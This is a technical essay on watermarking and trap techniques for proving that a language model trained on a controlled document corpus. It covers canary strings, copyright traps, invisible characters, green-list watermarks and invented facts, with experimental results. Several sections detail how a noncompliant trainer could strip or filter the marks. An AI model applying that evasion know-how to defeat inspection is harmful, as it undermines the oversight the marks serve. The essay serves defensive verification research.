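An inspector learns almost nothing from testing for a canary string if the trainer has deleted it from the training data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a trainer used the corpus. Suppose also that 1% of models trained without the corpus recite the string anyway, having picked it up from a discussion page. If trainers who use the corpus are careless and 70% of their models recite the string, a model's failure to recite it lowers the inspector's estimate to about 7%. If those trainers delete the string and only 2%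 of their models recite it, because the filter missed a garbled copy, the same result lowers the estimate only to 19.8%.

An authority that published only this string would therefore mostly catch people who made a mistake, and would need a hidden mark to catch anyone else.

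## Secret strings inserted into documents

An authority can turn a canary string into a hidden mark by not publishing it. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes this method for owners of large collections, such as newspapers. The owner draws a random seed, which serves as the key, uses a program to turn it into a sequence of random characters, and adds that sequence to the end of every document before release. To test a model, the owner measures its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the real sequence and on many others made from unused seeds. The p-value is the share of these other sequences with a lower loss than the real one, as in the earlier example of drawing one string from a thousand.

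Wei and colleagues trained small models on 100 million tokens to see what strengthens the mark. Marking more documents helped, but only slightly beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because averaging the loss over more characters makes it vary less across unused strings, so a real drop is easier to detect. The mark was weaker when they added unmarked training data and stronger when they used a larger model. With 256 marked documents and up to 12 billion tokens of data, a 70-million-parameter model memorized the string less as the data grew, while a 410-million-parameter model memorized it about equally well throughout.

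Wei and colleagues also tested a model of more realistic size, BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained mostly on public data. That data contains hashes, random-looking strings of hexadecimal digits that a program calculates from a file. Nobody put them there as marks, but a model can memorise them in the same way. The team took the most frequent hashes of three lengths from a set of question-and-answer sites in the data and counted how often each occurred in all 341 billion tokens. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times were reliably detectable with a false-positive rate of 5%. The longest hashes, of 128 digits, could be detectable after far fewer occurrences, and one that occurred only 12 times stood out by ten standard deviations. Two other hashes occurred often but gave weak results, because most of their copies were in a single document and so reached the model in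 fewer separate training steps.

A 5% false-positive rate is far too high for a treaty, and current models train on much more text than BLOOM did. If only a string's share of the data mattered, 90 occurrences in 341 billion tokens would correspond to about 2,600 in 10 trillion. Marking 2,000 of the 20,000 controlled documents would be slightly too few, and marking all of them would be more than enough. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since larger models memorise better. A trainer who adds the corpus in a short fine-tuning run also makes the string a much larger share of the data in that run.

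The weakness is that anyone who opens the document can see a line of gibberish at the end. Wei and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code and assume that ordinary cleaning would not remove it. They accept that a malicious developer could tamper with an obvious mark.

### Lookalike letters

Their other mark replaces letters with lookalikes, so it adds no visible gibberish. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains letters that look the same but count as different characters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". Wei and colleagues chose 28 substitutions that look identical in two common fonts. The seed determines which letters to replace in each word, and the word is then spelled the same way throughout the collection. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but the software that divides text into tokens splits the altered words differently. In their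 example, "have" goes from one token to as many as four, and a model trained on the marked documents learns these rare fragments.

This key is long, with about 2.5 random bits for each of roughly 118,000 distinct words in a collection of 256 documents, but the mark was only about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. It also got weaker when several owners used the method with different keys. A word has only a few possible altered spellings, so with enough owners nearly all of them occur in the training data. The model then no longer gives low probability to the spellings a given owner didn't use, which the test needs for comparison. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, put 50 lookalike marks into the same fine-tuning data, and the tests could not distinguish them from chance.

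A long key doesn't hide the lookalike letters. There is little reason for Cyrillic letters to appear inside words in an English laboratory report, so a trainer who checks for them can find the altered words and restore them without knowing the seed. In a test by Li and colleagues, just converting the text to lower case destroyed every lookalike mark.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers sometimes drew a street that didn't exist, so that a rival who copied the map would copy the street too. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to training data in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. Their trap is a passage that a language model writes from an empty prompt. The owner repeats this passage at random places in a document and uses it as the key.

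"Copyright Traps for Large Language Models" inserted traps into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. A small model trained on so much text memorises little, which made this a hard test. Two existing methods for telling whether a model has seen an unmarked book did barely better than guessing.

Meeus and colleagues measure success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the test rates a trap that was in the training data as more suspicious than a similar passage that wasn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

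The researchers altered 7,500 public-domain books and put one trap in each. Most of the traps were machine-written passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, inserted 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and ranged from very predictable text to text with a perplexity of about 100. Training included two passes over the altered books. To score a passage, the researchers divided the model's loss on it by the loss of another model, LLaMA-2 7B, so that an easily predicted passage would not look like a memorised one. For each combination of length and repetition, they compared 500 traps with 500 passages generated the same way but left out of the data.

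| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Short or rarely repeated traps did little better than chance. The traps' irrelevance to the book was not the problem, because when the researchers instead repeated 50-token excerpts from the books themselves 100 times, the AUC was 0.492. The best result, an AUC of 0.748, fell only to 0.697 when they compressed the model by rounding its weights to 4 bits each.

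A test with an AUC of 0.748 ranks the pair wrongly about one time in four, so a single trap would be weak evidence for an accusation. Several traps would give stronger evidence. If their scores were independent and roughly normally distributed, the average over 25 traps would differ from the average for a model not trained on them by more than four standard deviations. At 100 tokens and 1,000 copies each, those traps would take up 2.5 million tokens, or 2.5% of the 100-million-token controlled corpus.

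Licensed readers would probably notice 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, which would about double the length of the average book in the experiment (98,000 tokens). Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could spread traps over many articles, in a part of the page that browsers don't display. When they tried this on one page, the software that collects text for Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, picked up the trap. Laboratory reports that people read as files have fewer places to hide traps.

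Comparing the 1,000 copies with BLOOM's 90 isn't quite fair, because BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters and the trap copies were all in one book. The training software cut the book into sequences of 2,048 tokens. An average book with its traps fills about a hundred such sequences, with roughly ten copies in each. Wei and colleagues got weak results for hashes concentrated in one document, which suggests that concentrating the traps wastes many of the copies. An authority might do better by spreading one trap over 1,000 documents, although the trap experiment didn't test this.

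Wei and colleagues also object that the trap design includes no random draw and so cannot support a proper hypothesis test. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* similarly objects that the trap paper does not show how to limit false positives. Both are right about the paper, but the problem looks easy to fix, because the authority could choose the trap at random from many candidates.

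### Memorable marks and the filters that find them

In the trap experiment, traps were easier to detect when they were longer, repeated more often and less predictable. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable. This is a problem for the authority, because deduplication and perplexity filters use the same properties to flag text.

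The conflict between making traps detectable and keeping them from being filtered out is greatest for deduplication. A widely used method removes any passage of 50 tokens or more that has an exact copy elsewhere. The 25-token traps would pass, but they reached an AUC of only 0.557 even with 1,000 copies. The 100-token traps worked, but this filter would remove the repeats.

Meeus and colleagues thought this threat was limited because most developers removed duplicates of whole documents, which does not remove traps repeated within a single book. Searching for repeated passages took a lot of computation and could make a model worse at some tasks. The researchers also found that the kinds of rule-based and perplexity filters that developers had used did not affect their traps.

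Three of the same researchers were soon more concerned about deduplication. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists RefinedWeb, a large public dataset of web text, among those whose builders removed repeated passages of 50 tokens. The earlier paper had cited the same dataset as an example of deduplication by document. Both descriptions can be true, since a developer can use both methods, but the traps survive only deduplication by document. Li and colleagues point out that industrial developers don't disclose their exact cleaning procedures, so an authority can't safely assume they deduplicate only by document.

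*Mosaic Memory* proposes the *fuzzy trap* to get around the problem. The owner writes one reference passage of 100 tokens and replaces a few tokens in each further copy, in different places each time. A second language model suggests replacements that fit the surrounding words. The key is now the reference passage and the changes, but the inspector needs only the reference passage for the test.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model still learns a trap passage from imperfect copies by fine-tuning CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a different trap. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced in every copy, and 0.68 with 32 replaced, about a third of the passage. A passage that appeared only once gave 0.59. Models evidently piece a passage together from overlapping fragments.

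Four replacements at random places weren't quite enough to avoid the 50-token filter, since the longest run that two copies shared averaged 61 tokens. When the researchers spread the four replacements evenly through the passage, the average fell to 41 and the AUC was 0.86. Making the copies memorable therefore conflicts much less with hiding them from exact deduplication than it first appears. The AUCs come from fine-tuning, where ten copies were enough. They show that little is lost by varying the copies, but not how many fuzzy copies a model would need in a training run of trillions of tokens.

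Filters that look for near-copies would be harder to escape. Shilov and colleagues searched The Pile, a public training dataset, for near-copies. Of the repeated passages they sampled, almost 30% had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed. So a fuzzy trap looks fairly ordinary in web text, and a trainer who deleted every near-copy would also lose a lot of harmless text. But the controlled corpus is much smaller, and a trainer may not mind the loss.

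### Cleaning for quality and cleaning for marks

The reassuring results all concern filters that developers use to improve a model. These filters run over trillions of tokens, so each check must use little compute. They must also keep useful text, because wrongly deleting 5% of a trillion tokens loses 50 billion. A trap survives such a filter if it makes the document only slightly worse by the filter's measure.

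A single trap can have little effect on a document's perplexity. Suppose a 5,000-token report has a perplexity of 20, and the authority replaces 100 of its tokens with a trap whose perplexity is 100. The report's perplexity rises to only about 20.7. A filter that scores whole documents would be unlikely to detect the trap, even though the trap's perplexity is five times that of the surrounding text.

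A noncompliant trainer who has a leaked copy of the controlled corpus knows which text to suspect. The corpus is so small that the trainer could use 10,000 times as much compute on each token as a developer cleaning a trillion tokens, for the same total compute, so the expense that protected traps in 2024 does not protect them here. The trainer can examine short passages as well as whole documents, and can accept many false alarms, because losing 5% of the corpus may be acceptable if it removes the evidence.

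Laboratory documents are full of text that looks odd to a language model, such as sample numbers, tables of measurements and long chemical names. This helps the authority, because a filter that deleted everything odd would remove much of what the trainer wants to keep. A random string written as a sample number might therefore survive filtering better than one at the end of a news article, although a sample number that appears in 2,000 unrelated reports would still be suspicious.

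Neither trap paper tests a filter designed to find traps. Shilov and colleagues leave open whether the many filters now in use could remove fuzzy traps, and they concede that an informed and motivated trainer might be able to. Meeus and colleagues worry that publishing their work makes evasion easier. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) responds to the conflict in another way, using documents about an invented pie that repeat a fact in different words instead of repeating a passage.

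### Hidden characters

Unicode also contains characters that most programs don't display. Li and colleagues use 121 of them to mark documents without changing the visible text. Each mark consists of eight clusters of four characters. The first five clusters are the *cue* and the last three are the *reply*. They divide each document into chunks, then insert most of the cue between the words of one chunk and the reply between the words of the next. A model fine-tuned on enough of these documents learns to produce the reply when given the cue.

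The key is the secret pair of cue and reply, and there are at least 10²⁴ possible pairs. The inspector sends the model a chunk containing the cue and checks whether it returns the invisible reply. The inspector also tries pairs that nobody used, for comparison. Unlike the loss tests for random strings and traps, this test works on a chatbot that shows only its answers.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, usually with 40 marked. They detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%). Unused marks never produced their replies in more than 100,000 attempts. The models learned the marks rather abruptly. Mistral-7B gave the reply for 4% of the marked passages after training on 30 marked news articles, 30% after 40 and 77% after 50. Several owners could use the method at once, since it worked as well or better with 50 different marks in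 the data.

All of this concerns fine-tuning. Li and colleagues make no claim about pre-training, where each marked document would be a far smaller share of the data. The method could still work for the controlled corpus, because a noncompliant trainer may well add that corpus in a fine-tuning run. But later training, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers, might weaken the mark.

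Li and colleagues reconstructed six published data-cleaning pipelines and ran 130 invisible characters through them. Only the pipeline for The Pile removed any, and it removed seven. Some pipelines gave marked text a lower quality score and might discard the whole document, which is what the authority wants. PDFs removed far more characters, and only 20 of the 130 survived being put into a PDF and extracted again. An authority that distributes its laboratory reports as PDFs would have to use characters that survive this process.

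A trainer who knows about the method can easily defeat it by deleting the invisible characters. Software can detect them as readily as any letter, and an English report needs almost none of them. Deleting them all leaves the visible text unchanged, so the trainer loses no knowledge and doesn't need the key. Li and colleagues call their method "inherently brittle" against such a trainer and don't claim that it survives deliberate removal.

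The operator of a finished model could instead leave the training data alone and filter the model's answers. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT, through its public website, to repeat the 130 characters, only 32 came back. They were testing whether public chatbots block such characters as a safety measure, but the same kind of filter would hide a reply from an inspector.

Set side by side, the results show that each mark avoids some filters at the cost of a weakness elsewhere.

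| Mark | Key | Evidence of detection | Effect of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | The seed, or the string itself | Hashes in BLOOM-176B detectable from about 90 occurrences | Wei and colleagues assume ordinary cleaning spares it |
| Lookalike letters | The seed that picks the substitutions | About as strong as a 20-character random string, but fails with 50 marks at once | Conversion to lower case destroys it |
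| Copyright trap | The passage | AUC of 0.748 at best, in pre-training | Survives common quality filters, but not removal of repeated passages |
| Fuzzy trap | The reference passage and the changes | AUC of 0.87 with ten copies, in fine-tuning | Can avoid exact deduplication, untested against a targeted filter |
| Hidden characters | The cue and reply | 29 of 30 marks, in fine-tuning | Survive six pipelines almost intact, but are easily stripped |

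### Planted phrases that chatbots look up

A chatbot can also repeat a planted phrase without having trained on it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them in differently for each visitor. If Google's crawler saw "New York" and another company's saw "Los Angeles", a chatbot that later said "New York" had probably received the page through Google.

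The researchers left the sites up for two months and then, in March and April 2026, questioned 22 chatbots about them. Eighteen repeated the planted details. To guard against coincidence, the researchers ignored cases where only one detail matched, as well as matches on numbers, which chatbots often produce by chance. Ten of the 18 repeated details that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Twelve kept repeating details both after the researchers took some sites offline and after they added a file to the others asking all crawlers to stay away.

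The researchers think their short study mostly detected retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web or a stored copy of it while answering. Their questions told the chatbots to search the internet. The results therefore don't prove that the chatbots had trained on the pages, even though the chatbots kept giving these answers after the websites were gone. The researchers suggest that the same method could be used to study training data if applied over a longer period and at a larger scale.

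Retrieval also explains how such ordinary phrases could appear in a chatbot's answers. The planted details were common words, and each set was served to a single visitor, so they were neither unusual nor heavily repeated, but a chatbot that reads the page while answering doesn't need to have memorised them. As with recited canary strings, an inspector has to rule out a web search, and in this case also stored copies of the pages.

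The authority could still use the idea of giving each visitor a different version by putting a different secret string in each licensed reader's copy. If a model memorised one of the strings, the authority could tell whose copy had leaked. The strings would have to be easy enough for the model to memorise, and they would be subject to the same filters as any other mark in this family.

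## Marks hidden in the choice of words

Random strings, traps and invisible characters all add something to a document, so a filter can look for what was added. The synonym scheme described earlier only steers word choices that a writer has to make anyway, and its mark is a slight preference spread over thousands of those choices.

### Radioactive data

The idea comes from work on images. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out whether an image classifier had been trained on a particular dataset. Such a classifier turns a picture into several hundred numbers, called features, and has one direction in feature space for each class (dogs, teapots and so on). It assigns the picture to the class whose direction best matches the features.

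For each class, the researchers drew a random secret direction, which served as both the key and the carrier. They then changed the pixels of the marked pictures, too slightly for people to notice, so that the pictures' features shifted along that direction. The shift helps a classifier trained on these pictures recognise the class, so the classifier's own direction for that class turns slightly towards the secret one. An ordinary image watermark would leave no such trace, because a classifier learns only what helps with classification.

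The test measures the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For a model that was not trained on marked data, the secret direction is random. In a space of *d* features, the cosine then averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.045 for 500 features. A cosine of 0.1 would be mildly suspicious in one class, but overwhelming evidence if it appeared in each of a thousand classes. A network trained from scratch arranges its features differently from the network used for marking, so the researchers first fit a mapping between the two sets of features.

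They tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the pictures marked, they detected the mark in a standard network, ResNet-18, with a p-value below 0.0001, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. Two other networks gave lower p-values at 1%, but a third, VGG-16, gave about 0.007 and needed 2% of the pictures marked to get below 0.0001.

These figures require access to the model's weights. When the researchers could see only how well the model scored on marked and unmarked pictures, they needed about 20% of the data to be marked. They did better by training a second network to imitate the model's outputs and testing that network, which gave a p-value below 0.001 with 2% of the data marked.

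Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the trainer does nothing to counter the mark. They conceded that analyzing the model's internal features would likely reveal the marking direction, which is plausible because every marked picture of a class shifts the same way. They called their method a proof of concept that withstands only "blind" changes, such as a different network design, and hoped that others would address the harder case under Kerckhoffs's assumptions.

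### Green lists

A mark in text can avoid having one fixed direction by changing its preference at every token. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, do this with a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and others published in 2023 for labelling text written by language models. The scheme works while a model is writing:

1. A program combines the key with the last two tokens of the text and turns them into a single number.
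2. It uses this number to start a random number generator, which picks half of the vocabulary. These tokens are the *green list* for this position.
3. Before the model chooses its next token, the program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. The model chooses a token, and the program draws a new green list from the new last two tokens.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any token that isn't green by *e*^δ, which is about 55 when δ is 4. If two words fit equally well and only one is green, the model almost always takes the green one. If only one word makes sense, the model usually writes it whatever its colour. Sander and colleagues had a model reword a school science question with this boost, and it produced the ordinary-looking sentence "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" Of its tokens, 73% were green, compared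 with 47% in a rewording without the boost.

Because the list depends on the preceding tokens, "heat" can be green after one phrase and not after another. If the program ignored them, the same half of the vocabulary would be green everywhere, and a trainer might notice the preference just by counting words. Sander and colleagues found that using two preceding tokens also gave much stronger evidence than using none, because the test could count more distinct cases. But editing one token then also changes the green lists for the next two.

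Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. If the list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and *G* of the *N* tokens counted are green, then

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

To protect a corpus, the authority has a keyed model rewrite the documents and releases only the rewritten versions. The inspector later feeds these versions to the suspect model and counts how often the token it predicts as most likely to come next is on the green list for that position. A model trained on the marked text picks up some of its preference for green tokens, an effect called *radioactivity*, so more of its predictions should be green than if it had never seen the text.

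Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and the inspector finds 2,700 green words among 10,000 predictions. Chance would give about 2,500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43, so *z* is about 4.6. A model that wasn't trained on marked text would score that high about twice in a million tests. The preference for green words is far too weak to see in any one answer, but the test adds it up over many predictions.

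Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and inserted three marked benchmarks into a few of the 10,000 training batches. With 16 such batches, 53% of about 47,000 predictions on one benchmark were green, against 50% expected by chance, and the p-value was about 10⁻³⁹. With four batches, the p-value was 0.001 and the model's score on that benchmark rose by 4.3 percentage points.

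Their results also suggest that the trace grows stronger as the model gains more from the text. Smaller models had to see another of the benchmarks more often than the larger model did to raise their scores by about six points, but the p-values were then about the same. This is encouraging for an authority, since a trainer would find it hard to benefit from the corpus without the model picking up the mark. But those gains came from remembering questions and answers, and a model may learn a fact from a laboratory report without remembering its wording.

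Technical text is also harder to mark, because the rewriting model needs several acceptable words to choose from and a formula or a table of measurements offers almost none. Sander and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model damaged some mathematical questions. A 70-billion-parameter model repaired some of them, but it needed a δ of 8 to reach the share of green tokens that the smaller model reached with a δ of 2. They suggest putting marked filler text around such passages, though a trainer could cut the filler without losing any content.

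### What the key is worth to a trainer

A noncompliant trainer with the key can run the same count on the documents, where the preference for green tokens is much stronger than in a model. If the green list again holds a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked document of 500 tokens would have about 125 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.7. A marked document of the same length with half its tokens green has 250, so *z* is about 13. An unmarked document would score that high less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

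In the earlier example, the authority marked 2,000 of 20,000 documents, each 5,000 tokens long. A trainer with the key could flag every document with a *z* above 4. This would catch all 2,000 if half their tokens are green, and on average it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 18,000. A marked passage of about 50 tokens is enough to reach a *z* of 4, so the trainer could also check single paragraphs.

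The trainer needs so much less text than the inspector because the required number of tokens depends on the square of the excess. If ε is the excess of green tokens over chance,

$$N = \frac{z^2\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The excess is 0.25 in the marked document and 0.02 in the model's predictions. The inspector therefore needs about 156 times as many tokens to reach the same *z*.

If all 20,000 documents were marked, the trainer would have no unmarked documents to separate from the marked ones. A trainer with the key could still count green tokens to check whether it had reworded a document enough, and could run the inspector's test on its own model before release.

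### How much marked text must get through

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) measured how detection depends on the amount of marked text. They divided 1,500 documents about invented events into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and had a model rewrite each group with a separate key. They then continued training Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 131 million tokens of mostly ordinary text, with between one and 16 planned passes over the marked groups. Each key's text made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the training tokens.

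Detection ranged from near chance to perfect. The results below are for the smallest groups, which had about 94 documents and 53,000 tokens each. The AUC here compares whole models instead of passages.

| Planned passes over the marked text | Share of training tokens | AUC | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.42% | 0.9999 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
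| 16 | 0.80% | 1.00 | 10⁻²¹ |

An AUC of 0.84 looks respectable, but nobody could accuse a government on a p-value of 0.07.

The number of passes mattered more than the share. At a share of about 0.43%, one pass over 750 documents gave an AUC of 0.75 (from only two marked models), and two passes over 375 documents gave 0.72. Four passes over 188 documents gave 0.92, and eight passes over 94 documents gave almost 1. A trainer who makes one pass over the corpus therefore leaves much weaker evidence than one who repeats it. Splitting the documents among more keys also weakens the evidence for each key, so an authority that uses many keys to limit the damage from a leak makes detection harder.

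The same group ran larger tests on 10 billion tokens. After a single pass through half a million marked tokens, 0.005% of the total, the marks were undetectable. After eight or 16 passes, the test worked clearly on models trained from scratch, but poorly on models that had already trained on other text. A trainer who breaks the rules is more likely to start from a model of the second kind, although a short run late in training would be more like the smaller experiments.

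The inspector must also learn the model's top prediction after every position in the marked documents. Someone using a commercial chatbot might have to send one query per token, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt that this is practical with current services. The simpler method of counting green tokens in the model's own answers was too insensitive at these exposures. The inspector loses some sensitivity by not knowing how the trainer cut and joined the documents. When the researchers presented the text exactly as it had appeared in training, the AUC in the first row of the table rose from 0.57 to 0.71. If the suspect model has a different vocabulary, the inspector can score only the tokens that both vocabularies share.

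Older tests, which compare how well a model predicts suspected and unsuspected documents, did better in the same experiments and needed no mark. They separated the two kinds of model almost perfectly even after a single pass. But they require similar documents that the model has certainly not seen, and they don't provide an error rate. Most also require the model's probabilities, and some require the inspector to train models for comparison. Some green-list keys score high by chance on a particular model, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues rank the real key among a million random ones, which gives a p-value that doesn't depend on the usual formula.

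These results give a rough idea of how much marked text must survive a filter to be detected. The researchers reliably detected as little as about 53,000 tokens, or eleven documents from the controlled corpus, repeated about ten times in practice. If 2,000 documents carry the mark, a filter that removed 99% of them would leave 20, possibly enough to prove a violation by a trainer who repeats the text often. The required amount is probably higher, because ten passes over the whole corpus would make a run of a billion tokens, and eleven documents would be a much smaller share of that than in the experiment.

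A single training pass over 560,000 marked tokens, or about 110 documents, was not enough for detection. The full 2,000 documents contain 10 million tokens, and none of these experiments tried that many in one pass. In principle, the inspector could detect a very small preference for green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and the inspector can score 10 million separate predictions, an excess of 0.07 percentage points gives a *z* of 4.4. This assumes that the predictions are independent, which the accidental high scores give some reason to doubt.

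By the same formula, if a filter deletes three quarters of the marked documents and the model's preference on the rest is unchanged, *z* only halves. If a trainer instead rewords every document and this halves the preference, *z* also halves, but the trainer loses no documents. An authority should therefore worry less about filters that delete much of its corpus than about rewriting, and it has good reason to mark every document it can.

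### Word pairs

The green-list test is sensitive but intrusive, so a method that works from ordinary answers would be easier to put in an agreement. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, hide the mark in which words occur together. They take the words ranked 50th to 500th by frequency in a dataset and draw 250 random pairs from them to serve as the key. Wherever a text contains one word of a pair, a language model makes a small edit to include the other if it would fit. The model may also remove a word whose partner is missing.

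One school question originally asked which activity would help protect the habitats of animals. After three rounds of editing, it asked which action "by people on the planet" would protect the habitats of wildlife. The edits added "people" and "planet" and removed "activity" and "animals".

Huang and colleagues tested a model by asking it 20,000 times to write a question and answer, and counting which words appeared together in the replies. They then compared the counts for their secret word pairs with the counts for all the pairs they had not chosen. The inspector does not need the model's probabilities or vocabulary, and choosing the pairs at random limits false accusations.

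They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 benchmark questions and detected the mark at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs. A green-list test that also used only the models' answers succeeded in 10 of 60, but the green lists in this comparison had a weak boost (δ of 1 instead of 4). Detection weakened when they mixed in other text. When marked text made up 0.7% of the training tokens, the test gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.048 for the two larger models and fell to chance levels for the smaller ones. These results are weak by the standards of a treaty. The general question prompt also suited models that had just trained on questions, and an inspector looking for laboratory reports would probably need prompts that bring out similar text.

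The method preserves meaning better than full rewriting. Another language model judged that the correct answer survived in 96% of questions from one benchmark, compared with 82% after green-list rewriting by a smaller model. An error in one document out of six would make the controlled corpus useless to its licensed readers, so an authority using green lists would need a much better rewriting model and human checks.

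Huang and colleagues tested their mark against changes that resemble sloppy data processing. They deleted 20% or 30% of the words at random, replaced the same share with synonyms, or inserted emoji. On the model they used for this, the p-value usually stayed below 0.01 and was 0.03 at worst. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a filter could find the marked text, and they claim no protection against a trainer who deliberately rewrites it. The judge found the edited questions less fluent than green-list rewrites on two of the three benchmarks, which might help a filter find them. All of the tests concerned fine-tuning.

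The secret pairs would probably help a filter less than a green-list key would. Each question received only a few edits, so a single short document would contain little evidence of the mark, and the evidence has to be gathered across the whole dataset. But a trainer with the pairs could check its own model before release, as it could with a green-list key.

### Marks without a random key

Two other recent methods choose the words by a score instead of a random key. In *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A second model scores the original and all ten paraphrases by their most surprising tokens, using a measure that tends to rise once a model has trained on a text. The owner publishes a paraphrase that scores close to the original and keeps the original private. To test a suspect model, the owner uses it to score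 both versions and checks whether the published one scores higher relative to the original than it did with the second model.

Choosing a paraphrase with a similar score was essential. When the researchers picked paraphrases at random, the test wrongly indicated that a model had trained on one of the datasets, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵. When they always picked the highest-scoring paraphrase, the test missed models that had trained on the text, because the score was already too high for training to raise it noticeably.

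They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens that included four small marked datasets of 216 to 500 short documents each. Going by the token counts, each dataset made up between about 0.001% and 0.003% of the training text. The p-values ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶⁰, far stronger evidence than green lists gave at such low shares. This fits the finding by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that tests based on a model's probabilities are more sensitive.

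The p-values are hard to interpret literally, though. For a model that had not trained on the marked text, they were 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. A well-calibrated test should very rarely give three values that low out of four. None of the four fell below the threshold of 0.0001 that Shetty and colleagues set, but that threshold isn't a proven error rate, which a random key would have provided.

The method still depends on a secret, because the test requires the private originals. A trainer that got hold of them could train on them and avoid the mark entirely. The controlled corpus would be a difficult case, because licensed readers might insist on seeing the original wording of a protocol. Paraphrasing also worked less well on loosely structured conversational text, such as online forum posts.

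*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses no secret. It replaces the rarest words in each sentence with even rarer synonyms, such as "speedy" for "quick" and "sluggish" for "lazy". Models tend to remember rare words, so they remember the altered text better. In one test on book excerpts with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUC for telling whether the model had trained on an excerpt rose from 0.69 to 0.95. On a set of company emails, it rose only from 0.66 to 0.72.

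This procedure has no key, so anyone who knows the method and has the same synonym tool can repeat the word choices. The inspector still compares the marked text with similar text that the model hasn't seen, but neither the word choices nor the comparison uses a random draw. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the scheme fails now that its method is public.

### Whether a filter could notice the wording

LexiMark is also the only one of these word-choice methods with a reported check for stealth. German and colleagues say that perplexity tests on the fine-tuned model can't find their mark, that it survives minor edits, and that it remains detectable after the model is trained further to follow instructions. A trainer who expects this mark has a more direct clue than perplexity, since the marked documents contain unusually many rare words for their subject.

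To prevent false accusations, Shetty and colleagues choose paraphrases whose scores match those of the originals. This should also make the documents look normal to a filter that uses a similar score, but they don't report testing it. A trainer could still suspect that a document was paraphrased by a machine, but that would be weak evidence of a mark because so many people now edit their writing with language models.

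A green-list watermark with a δ of 4 also distorts the model's choices considerably, and the distortion is not guaranteed to be undetectable without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest replacing green lists with a watermark that no practical program could distinguish from unmarked output without the key. A trainer who knew the method but not the key would then be unable to filter out marked documents.

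But the model being trained has no key either, and it must learn enough of the preference for the inspector to detect it later. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a mark can be both learnable and indistinguishable from ordinary text. If no mark can be both, a sufficiently good filter could detect any word-choice mark strong enough to leave a trace in a model.

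## Invented facts and planted associations as marks

A filter that examines wording has little to detect if the wording is ordinary, so an authority can put the mark in the documents' content instead. The documents contain a claim that appears nowhere else, and a model that can reproduce it must have learnt it from them. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* tests this idea with plausible facts about things that don't exist.

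### The Heritage Pie

The owner starts with a category, such as food, clothing or buildings. A language model invents a name for something in that category and lists 50 real candidates for each of several attributes. The owner then picks one per attribute at random. The paper's main example is the Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. A second language model then writes as many documents about the pie as the owner needs, each in different words.

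Four lists of 50 allow 6.25 million different pies. Anyone who opens the documents can read the recipe, so only its falseness is secret.

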